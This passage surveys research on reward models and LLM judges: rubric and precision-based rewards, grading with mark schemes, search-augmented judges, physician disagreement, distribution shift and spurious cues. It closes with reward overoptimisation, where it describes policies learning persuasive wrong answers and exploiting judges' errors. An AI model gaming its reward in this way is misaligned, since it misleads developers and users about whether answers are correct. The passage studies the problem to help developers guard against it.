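A better judge doesn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the medical experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues had compared these models with human experts on individual criteria, so it is less certain that doctors would share the models' overall preference.

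Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe this as recall without precision. A rubric score measures how much of the required content an answer covers (recall), but not how much of the answer is worth reading (precision). Their method, FORK, splits the answer into sentences and counts those that a model judges both correct and necessary. To assess necessity, it gives each criterion one unit of credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address the criterion, so four sentences making the same point get a quarter each. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets for that answer. If P is the share of sentences that pass both tests and R is the rubric score, the reward is

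(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

where a larger β gives more weight to R. They trained a small Qwen model on medical questions and had GPT-5.4 assess the results.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length, relative to original | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Rubric with two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
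| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

The two general criteria, which required every part of the answer to be correct and necessary, barely helped, perhaps because they were only two among many. FORK had slightly lower recall but avoided most of the padding.

However, FORK penalises all errors equally. Suppose the hospital answer has 20 sentences, of which 15 are correct and necessary and one gives the dangerous advice to keep replacing lines. With β = 1, the answer's reward is 0.80. Deleting the dangerous sentence raises the reward only to 0.82, so training does little to discourage a rare but harmful mistake. The grader also has to recognise from its own knowledge that the advice is wrong.

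### Following a mark scheme

School exams are an easier case, because the answers are short and examiners write detailed mark schemes. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read a question, its mark scheme and a student's answer, reason about them, and give a mark.

The method starts with answers the model marked wrongly. After each step of the model's reasoning, it calculates the expected mark from the probability the model assigns to every possible mark. Suppose an answer deserves 4, and the expected mark drops from 3.5 to 2.2 when the model rejects a correct phrase because the mark scheme words it differently. The model then rewrites that step using a checklist of marking points. If it can reach the right mark from the new step, the corrected reasoning becomes training data. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward falls in proportion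 to the distance between the model's mark and the human mark, as with DeepSeek's verifier, but there is also a penalty if the expected mark strays too far from the human mark during the reasoning.

Average agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, rose from 0.727 to 0.794 on unseen questions from a Chinese benchmark covering history, geography and physics. This version of Cohen's kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their size. Gains were smaller on unseen science questions at the level of GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16. Agreement rose from 0.524 to 0.575 in biology and from 0.456 to 0.487 in physics, with only two or three unseen questions in each subject. The trained model still gave the examiner's exact mark less than half the time.

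A grader that has learned roughly how many marks similar answers usually get can match examiners' marks without following the mark scheme. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing the scheme in ways whose effect on the correct mark they could calculate. When they rescaled the points, the marks should have changed in proportion. Excluding marks of zero, the size of the change was off by an average of 73% for the original model and 51% after training. A developer who corrects a flawed rubric therefore can't assume that the rewards will change accordingly.

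### Looking up evidence

Reference answers and rubrics leave many claims in a long answer unchecked. A reward model that can search for evidence might catch some errors in these claims without an expert having to anticipate them. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads a question and two answers and searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature. It can search several times before it chooses the better answer and briefly explains why.

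Hu and colleagues built the training data without human labels. A language model wrote a question based on a document and answered it twice, once with the document and once without. The researchers labelled the answer written with the document as the better one and produced about 27,000 such pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained received a reward of 1 for choosing the better answer, plus up to 0.5 for using the right search tools, and nothing for a wrong choice. It searched far too much when they rewarded good tool use even after a wrong choice, but avoided searching and became less accurate when they didn't reward tool use at all.

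| Reward model | Accuracy on OpenReward's own test pairs | Average on two outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenReward | 91.3% | 78.5% |
| RM-R1, further trained on OpenReward's pairs, no search | 68.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with search | 63.2% | – |
| RRM-7B, no search | 54.3% | 78.1% |
| RM-R1, no search | 54.2% | 70.5% |

The gap between OpenReward and the version of RM-R1 trained on the same pairs suggests that searching helps a great deal on this test. But Hu and colleagues built the test pairs in the same way as the training pairs. OpenReward may have learned to recognise an answer written with the help of a document, and its searches may sometimes find that same document. The labels are also correct only if the document always improved the answer.

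OpenReward's lead over RRM-7B shrinks to 0.4 percentage points on the outside benchmarks, although RRM-7B trained on about 15 times as many examples. RRM-7B is slightly ahead on one of them, RewardBench. Neither result establishes how well OpenReward scores long answers from other sources. RewardBench's answers average only 93 tokens, compared with about 600 in OpenReward's own test.

Searching works best for claims that somebody has already checked and published. It can confirm that a clinical trial had the result stated in an answer, but deciding whether that result applies to a particular patient requires judgement. OpenReward also only compares two answers, so it has to rank one higher even when both are dangerous.

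### General instructions

The simplest design requires no preparation for individual questions. A model reads the question and the answer, is told to consider qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and gives an overall mark. This was the least effective reward in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, however, the judges without a rubric were the ones that detected the decline in the trained policy's answers.

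The difference may lie partly in the judges, since Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and Mahmoud and colleagues used much stronger models. The judge also mattered in Hiss and colleagues' work on school mathematics, where the same training method lowered a small model's accuracy when that model ranked its own solutions but raised it by 2.5 percentage points when a 30-billion-parameter model ranked them. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges had the further advantage that the policy had not trained on their verdicts.

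A judge with general instructions can penalise any fault it notices, including ones that no rubric lists. But it misses errors it lacks the knowledge to recognise, and its instructions don't specify how to weigh a missing warning against three unnecessary paragraphs. Two judges following the same instructions may therefore give quite different marks.

### The ceiling set by expert disagreement

Researchers test all these kinds of judges against experts, who often disagree about open-ended answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, while the disagreement rate for competition proofs in the Open Proof Corpus was just under 10%.

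Suppose every case has a correct verdict. By the same calculation as for those proofs, a disagreement rate of 22.5% means that each physician is wrong about 13% of the time if their errors are independent. A judge that was always right would agree with a given physician only 87% of the time, and a judge exactly as reliable as the physicians would agree 77.5% of the time. A judge that agreed 82% of the time might be more reliable than a physician, or it might have learned mistakes that physicians tend to share, in which case the physicians' errors aren't independent. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these possibilities. If physicians disagree because they value different things, a case may have no single correct verdict.

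Many claims that models judge as well as experts come from tasks on which experts often disagree with each other, so they are weak evidence that the models are reliable judges. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, the best models agreed with experts at a kappa of about 0.60, and two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting information, but 0.47 to 0.71 on diagnosis and safety, where physicians agreed with each other at 0.57 to 0.73.

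A judge's measured agreement with experts depends on which expert verdict it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge whose agreement was 0.83 when matching any one expert was enough, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

Even when physicians agree with each other, current model judges can score answers differently. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 physician scores and tested three frontier models on five tasks, counting close scores as agreement. On questions about managing patients, physicians agreed with each other 95% of the time, while the best model agreed with them 84% of the time. On a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians in 68% of cases, about as often as they agreed with each other. GPT-5 agreed with them in only 30% of cases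 and Claude Opus 4.6 in only 28%, even though all three models had the same rubric.

A few expert scores closed much of this gap. Buckley and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 2 to 46 cases per task. Training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised its agreement with physicians on the 19-point rubric from 46% to 61%. Agreement on published diagnostic puzzles rose from 82% to 92%, level with the physicians. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead of training on them didn't help consistently. The published rubric evidently omitted part of the standard these physicians applied. A judge trained this way learns one panel's standard, including its biases, and another panel might have scored the same answers differently.

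More context might reduce some of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the question lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the question was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and differences in physicians' strictness explained little of the variation in their verdicts. Some physicians may have been inconsistent, but no physician graded the same case twice, so how often this happened is unknown.

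### Confident answers

A single counterexample refutes a mathematical claim, however elegant the proof, but one patient who does badly on a drug doesn't refute the claim that it suits most patients with a certain condition. A judge also can't verify that claim from the answer alone. Hu and colleagues note that errors in long answers may be subtle and spread over many claims. A judge that can't check the claims may rely instead on good structure and fluent prose, which are visible at once.

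Confidence is particularly hard to score. An answer that presents a probable diagnosis as certain overstates the evidence, even if the diagnosis turns out to be correct. It would still get full credit if it were scored only on whether it named the right diagnosis. To detect the overconfidence, a judge has to know how strong the evidence is, and experts may disagree about that.

Even rubrics for reasoning can reward a good guess. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening words of medical cases, which typically run to over 1,000 words, and had their trained judge mark its answers. With at most 50 tokens, or about 40 words, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the diagnostic puzzles, but ranked it first for only 12%. On all four cases marked with the 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning, it earned at least 80% of the points within 50 tokens, before it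 had seen most of the evidence that a sound diagnosis would have to take into account. Buckley and colleagues suggest that it matched a few details to a typical patient and wrote the kind of answer that scores well.

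## Using a reward model outside the domain it was trained on

Developers want to use a reward model on questions, answers and subjects that its training labels didn't cover. Whether they can depends on which of these three differs from the training data.

### Three kinds of shift

The questions may differ from those in the training data. For example, a reward model trained on school mathematics may have to score olympiad solutions, which use theorems that rarely appear in that data and can contain subtler errors.

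Even on familiar questions, a reward model may have to judge solutions that use unfamiliar methods. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the largest of five different numbers whose ten pairwise sums are 101 to 109 and 111. GPT-4o analysed the sums and calculated, a large Qwen model set up equations, and a small Qwen model tried out numbers and got the answer wrong. Each number appears in four of the sums, so one valid step is to add all ten and divide by 4 to get the total of the five numbers. A reward model trained only on trial-and-error solutions might treat that step as an unexplained leap. Training a policy also changes its solutions in this way.

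What counts as a good argument may depend on the subject. Lawyers argue by analogy with decided cases, and historians weigh unreliable sources against each other. A reward model that rejects every non-deductive step would reject much good legal reasoning. One that checks only whether the steps fit together might accept an argument built on a case that a higher court has overruled.

These shifts often occur together, as they probably did when OpenReward's large lead on its own test pairs nearly vanished on outside benchmarks.

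### Cues that stop working

A reward model learns whatever separates the better answers from the worse ones in its training data, even if that isn't what made them better. Suppose every better answer reasons correctly and puts its result in a box, while every worse one reasons incorrectly and puts its result under a heading. A reward model that gives 3 extra points for a box and one that gives 3 extra points for correct reasoning both have a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.05 per comparison, so the loss doesn't favor either. On new answers with the formats swapped, the model that rewards boxes ranks every pair wrongly.

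In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in the mathematics questions of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's ranking accuracy from over 95% to 73%. This was still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the model wasn't relying on format alone, but its original score had greatly overstated its ability to judge mathematics.

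They also tried 27 other changes, from paraphrases and typing errors to deliberately misleading comments in code. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, these changes cut the accuracy of a reward model with standard training from 86.6% to 65.9%. Penalising the model during training for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently reduced the drop from 20.7 to 15.8 percentage points. On ordinary chat questions, it reduced the drop from 15.3 to 7.9 points but lowered accuracy on the unaltered questions by 3 points.

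Correcting a reward model's bias can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer almost three times as long. An older model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

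Beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" cut the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. This bias would be especially harmful in medicine or law, where a good answer often has to express doubt. The reward models also scored answers partly by how closely they resembled the writing of particular language models, so their scores are likely to be less reliable when a different model writes the answers.

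Fein and colleagues could remove some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over answers with a given feature, such as hedging, and over answers without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then replaced each activation h with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. This reduced the biases about length, hedging and the order of options, but it didn't work well for flattery or for the writing style of particular models. It also requires somebody to know which bias to look for.

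Even a short phrase can change a reward model's score. In an example from *RewardExplainer* (2026), a question quotes the statement that FM systems are used for entertainment and asks what is used for entertainment. A correct answer scored 2.27 with the words "According to the statement" and 0.86 without them. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the version with the phrase is 80%. Some readers may prefer it slightly, but both versions are equally correct.

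However, stable scores do not make a reward model reliable. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that rephrasing usually changed the scores of two mathematical process reward models by less than 0.1, yet one of them largely failed to detect when a solution was paired with an unrelated question.

### From mathematics to law and philosophy

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested math-trained process reward models on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B made 16 attempts at each of about 150 questions per subject. The researchers gave each attempt its lowest step score, added up the scores of attempts that reached the same answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. They compared this weighted vote with a plain majority vote.

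| Subject | Majority vote | Weighted by Math-Shepherd | Weighted by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| Physics | 58.5% | 61.9% | 61.5% |
| Biology | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Law | 35.9% | 37.2% | 36.3% |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 44.7% | 45.2% |
| All except mathematics | 56.6% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

The reward models helped in physics, which uses a lot of mathematics, but hardly at all in biology or philosophy. The test is lenient because a reward model that gave every attempt the same score would still match the majority vote. When Zeng and colleagues instead picked the highest-scoring attempt, the mathematical reward models did no better than a majority vote in subjects outside mathematics.

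They then trained a reward model, VersaPRM, on about 84,000 solutions to questions from all 14 subjects. In law, weighting the votes by its scores improved accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, while using the Qwen reward model's scores improved it by 1.3. The variety of subjects mattered as well as the amount of data. A version trained on a random sample from all subjects did better overall than one trained on the same amount of mathematics data from the collection, and it was slightly better even on mathematics.

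This is good evidence for training on many subjects, but little evidence about transfer to a subject without labels, since VersaPRM had labels from every subject in the test. To produce those labels, Llama 3.1 70B was given the correct answer and looked for the first bad step in each solution. In a small manual check, the researchers agreed with 83% of its verdicts that a solution was entirely correct. When they removed the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from its instructions, agreement on these solutions fell to 7%.

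Missing knowledge may explain some of the original failure. Zeng and colleagues got worse results when they started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, even after training it on all the subjects, and they attribute this to its limited general knowledge. A reward model without legal knowledge can't detect a false statement about the law, even if it has learned to assess arguments.

*ContextPRM* (2025) tries to rely less on such knowledge by training a reward model to judge whether each step follows sensibly from the one before. It reuses VersaPRM's solutions with new labels. In nine subjects far from mathematics, its weighted vote beat the majority vote by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM, though it did about 2 points worse than VersaPRM in mathematics. But a reward model given only the question and one earlier step can't detect that a conclusion contradicts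 something three steps back.

Scoring steps may itself be a disadvantage in new subjects. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained four types of reward model on the same 14 subjects. Two scored whole answers and two scored steps, and one of each pair wrote a critique first. They tested all four on answers from five models, only one of which had written the training answers. The type that wrote a critique before scoring the whole answer was the most reliable overall, and the type that wrote critiques of individual steps was the least reliable. In mathematics alone, scoring steps had worked better than scoring whole answers for reward models that didn't write critiques.

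Lee and colleagues blame noisy step labels and the length of the answers. If a reward model has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, independently of the others, it accepts 86% of sound five-step solutions but only 54% of sound twenty-step ones. It may also reject a solution in which a mistake is later corrected. In a collection of human-labelled mathematical solutions, 15.3% contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. However, the comparison favours scoring whole answers, since it counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. A proof should be rejected if it contains even one uncorrected bad step.

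### From symbolic puzzles to mathematics

A developer could also train a reward model in a domain where labels are cheap and certain, and hope that it learns to recognise invalid steps in general. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, did this with logic puzzles generated by a program:

1. The program builds a chain of deductions from rule templates, and a symbolic prover checks every step.
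2. It replaces one step with an error, such as a rule applied backwards.
3. It works out the later steps again as if the wrong step were true, so the rest of the argument remains coherent.
4. It checks that the altered step really is invalid, usually by confirming that it doesn't follow from the steps before it.
5. A model translates the correct and the faulty chains into ordinary language with the same names and background.

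The responses in each pair differ mainly in their reasoning, so length and format do little to distinguish them. The location of the first error is also known without expert labels.

Chi and Wang tested the result on ProcessBench, in which people have marked the first wrong step in machine-written mathematical solutions. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, A on faulty solutions and B on correct ones:

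F1 = 2AB / (A + B).

A model that finds the error in 10% of faulty solutions and recognises 90% of correct ones scores only 18%, so a model can't score well by approving almost everything.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.1 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 puzzle solutions and 19.2 after 20,000. This is some evidence of transfer, but 19.2 is far too low for a useful verifier. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human labels for mathematics scored 56.5 on the same benchmark, according to Zhu and colleagues. Llama could barely do the task before training, so part of its improvement may come from learning how to report an error. Puzzle templates also produce a limited range of errors, and none of them teach a model when a theorem applies.

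### Merging specialists

In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained separate 7-billion-parameter judges for mathematics, code and safety, then merged them into one. Transfer between domains was uneven. On RewardBench, training on mathematics alone raised a judge's accuracy on code from 86.8% to 91.6% but lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%.

To merge the specialists, Su and colleagues have a new judge write a critique of two answers. The specialist in that subject then reads the critique and assigns its own probability to every token. The training signal for a token is

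log q − log p,

where q is the specialist's probability and p is the new judge's. A positive value makes the token more probable, and a negative value makes it less so. The new judge therefore gets feedback on every part of its critique, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning only tells it whether the final verdict was right. Su and colleagues also adjust the weight of each subject, because long mathematical critiques would otherwise dominate the training.

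The merged judge mostly did better than one trained on all three subjects together, including on some tasks outside them. Its accuracy on chat was 61.0%, compared with 58.1% for the jointly trained judge, though the original model was less than 2 points behind at 59.4%. When the judges had to pick the best of several answers, the merged judge was 5.3 points ahead of the jointly trained judge on creative writing and 6.8 points ahead on professional writing. But when they compared pairs of creative texts, the merged judge scored 65.0% and the jointly trained judge 67.7%. The results for creative writing depend on how the test is set up, so it is hard to argue that the merged judge has learned a general standard of good writing.

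### Looking up solved examples

Zhu and colleagues address the problem by showing the reward model similar work that has already been marked. Their system, RetrievalPRM, finds similar questions much as MemReward does, but puts them and their solutions in the prompt. For each step it judges, it also searches the solutions to related questions for similar steps. Searching only these solutions helps avoid false matches, such as matching a step where p is a prime number with one where p is a probability.

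On ProcessBench, average F1 was 59.9 without retrieval, 65.0 with similar questions, 63.0 with similar steps and 65.8 with both. Retrieval helped most on the easiest problems, adding 9 points on the primary-school set and between 3.6 and 6.4 on the three harder sets. A database of solved exercises may contain nothing useful for a research problem or for a subject with no labelled examples.

A more capable general model may be a better remedy. QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen reasoning model from 2024, scored 71.5 on the same test without retrieval, although it is over four times the size of RetrievalPRM. Most of the evidence on transfer comes from reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and current frontier models probably perform better on unfamiliar questions.

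### Ranking answers and training a policy

Papers on reward models often conflate the claim that a reward model ranks unfamiliar answers correctly with the claim that a policy trained on its scores improves. Ranking only requires the reward model to choose among answers that an existing policy has written. During training, the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. A mistake that rarely affects which answer is ranked best can then affect most of the policy's answers.

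Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tested both claims in mathematics. They compared an ordinary process reward model with their own version, which estimates the probability h_t that step t goes wrong if all the earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is

r_t = log(1 − h_t),

so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct. Since r_t is never positive, a policy can't raise its total by adding unnecessary steps.

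| | Ordinary process reward model | Zhang and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 128 attempts, 500 MATH problems | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Policy trained on the scores, 500 MATH problems | 71.6% | 77.8% |
| Policy trained on the scores, 2024 AIME | 10.0% | 43.3% |

The two reward models were nearly equal at choosing answers, but training with them produced very different policies. With the ordinary one, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the last row compares 3 correct answers with 13. The ranking and training tests also started from different models. Even so, the results are a clear reason not to choose a reward model for training by its ranking accuracy alone.

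Nearly all the evidence for transfer to new subjects comes from ranking answers or finding errors. Zeng and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and *ContextPRM* used their reward models to select answers. Chi and Wang tested whether theirs could find mistakes, as did Zhu and colleagues. Su and colleagues measured how often their judge chose the preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried subjects such as biology and history, but only for selecting answers. Zeng and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their model, VersaPRM, would work as a reward for training.

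A policy's improvement in a new subject doesn't show that its reward model would work there. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles with checkable answers. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 36.4% to 60.6%, although no reward model had scored any mathematics. The researchers suspect that the training activated abilities the model already had. MemReward's good results on benchmarks from which it had no labels also measure the policy's performance, and could have the same explanation.

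A better test would be to train a policy on a reward model's scores in a subject where the reward model had no training labels, then have experts grade the policy's answers. A second policy trained on shuffled scores would serve as a control, as the coin-toss rewards did for MemReward.

### Detecting unfamiliar answers

A reward model that can detect when it has seen too few similar cases could abstain and pass the comparison to a better judge. A score difference near zero may indicate this, but it may also mean that the answers are about equally good, in which case experts would disagree too and more expertise is unlikely to settle the comparison. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) separately estimates the uncertainty that comes from having seen too few similar cases, and sends only comparisons where it is high to a stronger model.

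*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses a simpler rule for a judge of harmful responses. If the judge gives a probability p that a response is harmful, its confidence is

c = max(p, 1 − p),

and responses with c below a threshold go to a second judge. With a threshold of 0.8, a response with p = 0.3 has a confidence of 0.7 and gets a second look. A harmful response with p = 0.05 has a confidence of 0.95, so the second judge never sees it.

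Distribution shift can make these confident mistakes more common. Suppose a judge makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts on familiar answers, and 60 of them are among the verdicts it is unsure about. If a perfect second judge reviewed the unsure verdicts, 40 mistakes would remain. If the first judge makes 300 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts on a new subject, but still only 60 where it is unsure, 240 would remain. A reward model that relies on a misleading cue, such as length or format, may be most confident where the cue is strongest. Developers therefore need experts to check some of the confident verdicts in the new subject too.

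## How training against a judge makes the judge less accurate

A judge may make few mistakes when a developer tests it before training on the policy's own answers in the relevant subject. Its error rate can still rise sharply during training, even though the judge doesn't change, because training makes the answers it accepts more common, including the wrong ones.

### How accepted errors spread

Each round of training starts from the policy that the previous round changed, so small effects can build up.

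Suppose that 30% of the policy's initial answers are correct, 65% contain ordinary errors and 5% contain persuasive errors. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, 10% of those with ordinary errors and 95% of those with persuasive errors, which can look tidier than correct answers. For simplicity, assume that after each round of training the policy produces the three kinds of answer in the proportions found among the accepted ones.

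| Rounds | Correct answers | Persuasive errors | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 35% | 16% |
| 1 | 68% | 13% | 69% | 46% |
| 2 | 79% | 19% | 81% | 84% |
| 5 | 72% | 28% | 84% | 95% |
| 10 | 52% | 48% | 87% | 95% |
| 20 | 16% | 84% | 93% | 95% |

The model's answers become more accurate at first because the judge rejects most ordinary errors, which soon disappear. Persuasive errors then slowly replace correct answers because the judge accepts these errors slightly more often. The share of answers the judge accepts keeps rising even as accuracy falls.

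If the judge had accepted only 70% of the persuasive errors, the policy would eventually have stopped making them. The judge's rate of accepting wrong answers would still have risen towards 70%, but the policy would have kept improving. A rising error rate is therefore a warning, and it does lasting harm when the judge accepts some kind of error at a higher rate than correct answers.

Training can only reward an error that the policy makes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore rank kinds of error by the rate at which the policy produces them multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts them. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to give 14 kinds of worthless answer, each at a low rate, and then trained it against seven judges. In 12 of the main runs, the policy came to rely on one of these kinds. The first kind it exploited had the highest product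 in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard questions, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. It never exploited a judge on easy questions. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, which compares eight attempts at the same question. An attempt gets a weight of about 2.5 in the update if it is the only one the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. A worthless answer that the judge wrongly accepts therefore has a large effect on a hard question, where few attempts are accepted. However, without the initial teaching, the policy did not exploit any judge within 300 steps, so the experiment is better evidence about which error spreads first than about how often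 exploitation happens in ordinary training.

### The same questions with different answers

When a judge is used on questions from a new subject, a developer can measure how its accuracy changes by labelling a sample of answers in that subject. But when training changes the policy's answers, a labelled sample stops representing them as the policy changes further.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, demonstrated this with school mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote answers, judged them without a reference answer, and was then trained to favour the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou also kept a copy of the original judge and had it mark the model's answers to the same 128 questions from before and after training. This copy accepted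 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. When Zhou rewarded agreement with an answer key instead, this inflation did not appear.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou had told the policy to answer without reasoning first. If A is the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers accepted and M the share of correct answers rejected, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − A)F − A·M ≤ 1 − A.

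If a policy is right 20% of the time, the gap can be at most 80 percentage points, and the measured gap was 73.5. When the policy could reason, it started at 84% accuracy on another set of problems, and the gap was only 8.6 points. The danger is greatest on tasks the policy usually gets wrong, many of which are also the hardest for people to check.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against those smaller models, and tracked the policies' scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

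They measured how far a policy π had moved from its starting point π₀ by the KL divergence, the average of

log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

over the answers y that the new policy writes. If every answer it writes has become about 55 times as probable as before, the KL divergence is log 55, or about 4. The formulas use its square root, d.

Optimisation took two forms. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This needs no training, and its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The other form was reinforcement learning. With the starting policy's true reward set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that

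- R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection,
- R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here a describes the early gain and b the later loss. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true reward under best-of-n selection peaks at 1 when d = 2. The KL divergence is then 4, which corresponds to choosing the top-scoring of about 148 answers. At d = 4 the true reward is back to zero, so picking the top-scoring answer out of about 24 million would be no better than picking one at random.

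With the same a and b, the reinforcement learning formula peaks much later, at d = e³, or about 20. The later peak doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because each method has its own fitted a and b, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain in score.

The decline in true reward requires errors in the reward model that get worse in the direction the policy is moving. For example, longer answers may be better within the range the reward model was trained on and worse beyond it, while its score keeps rising with length. Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the true reward then rises by half as much as the score, so it grows more slowly but never falls.

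Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted at n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true reward. For two policies of different sizes, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might fail for models that can actively manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

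### What later work changed

The rise and fall also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the result supports the rise and fall more than it supports the formula's logarithmic term.

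Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings little benefit and risks a decline. Doubling the number of comparisons raises log M by only 0.69, so it justifies very little extra movement. If the proportionality were exact, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the best gain by only about 40%.

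Aouad and colleagues' experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, fit this rule well, although for the smallest reward model a gain proportional to log M fit almost equally well. The theory assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, which is pessimistic about what a reward model can learn. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and left policy training to future work.

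Some policies do not improve even at first. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics in 12 pairings with judges that saw no reference answers. Average accuracy on held-out questions did not rise by more than four percentage points in any pairing, but the judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with four of the judges.

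| Judge | Accuracy, before and after 150 steps | Answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |

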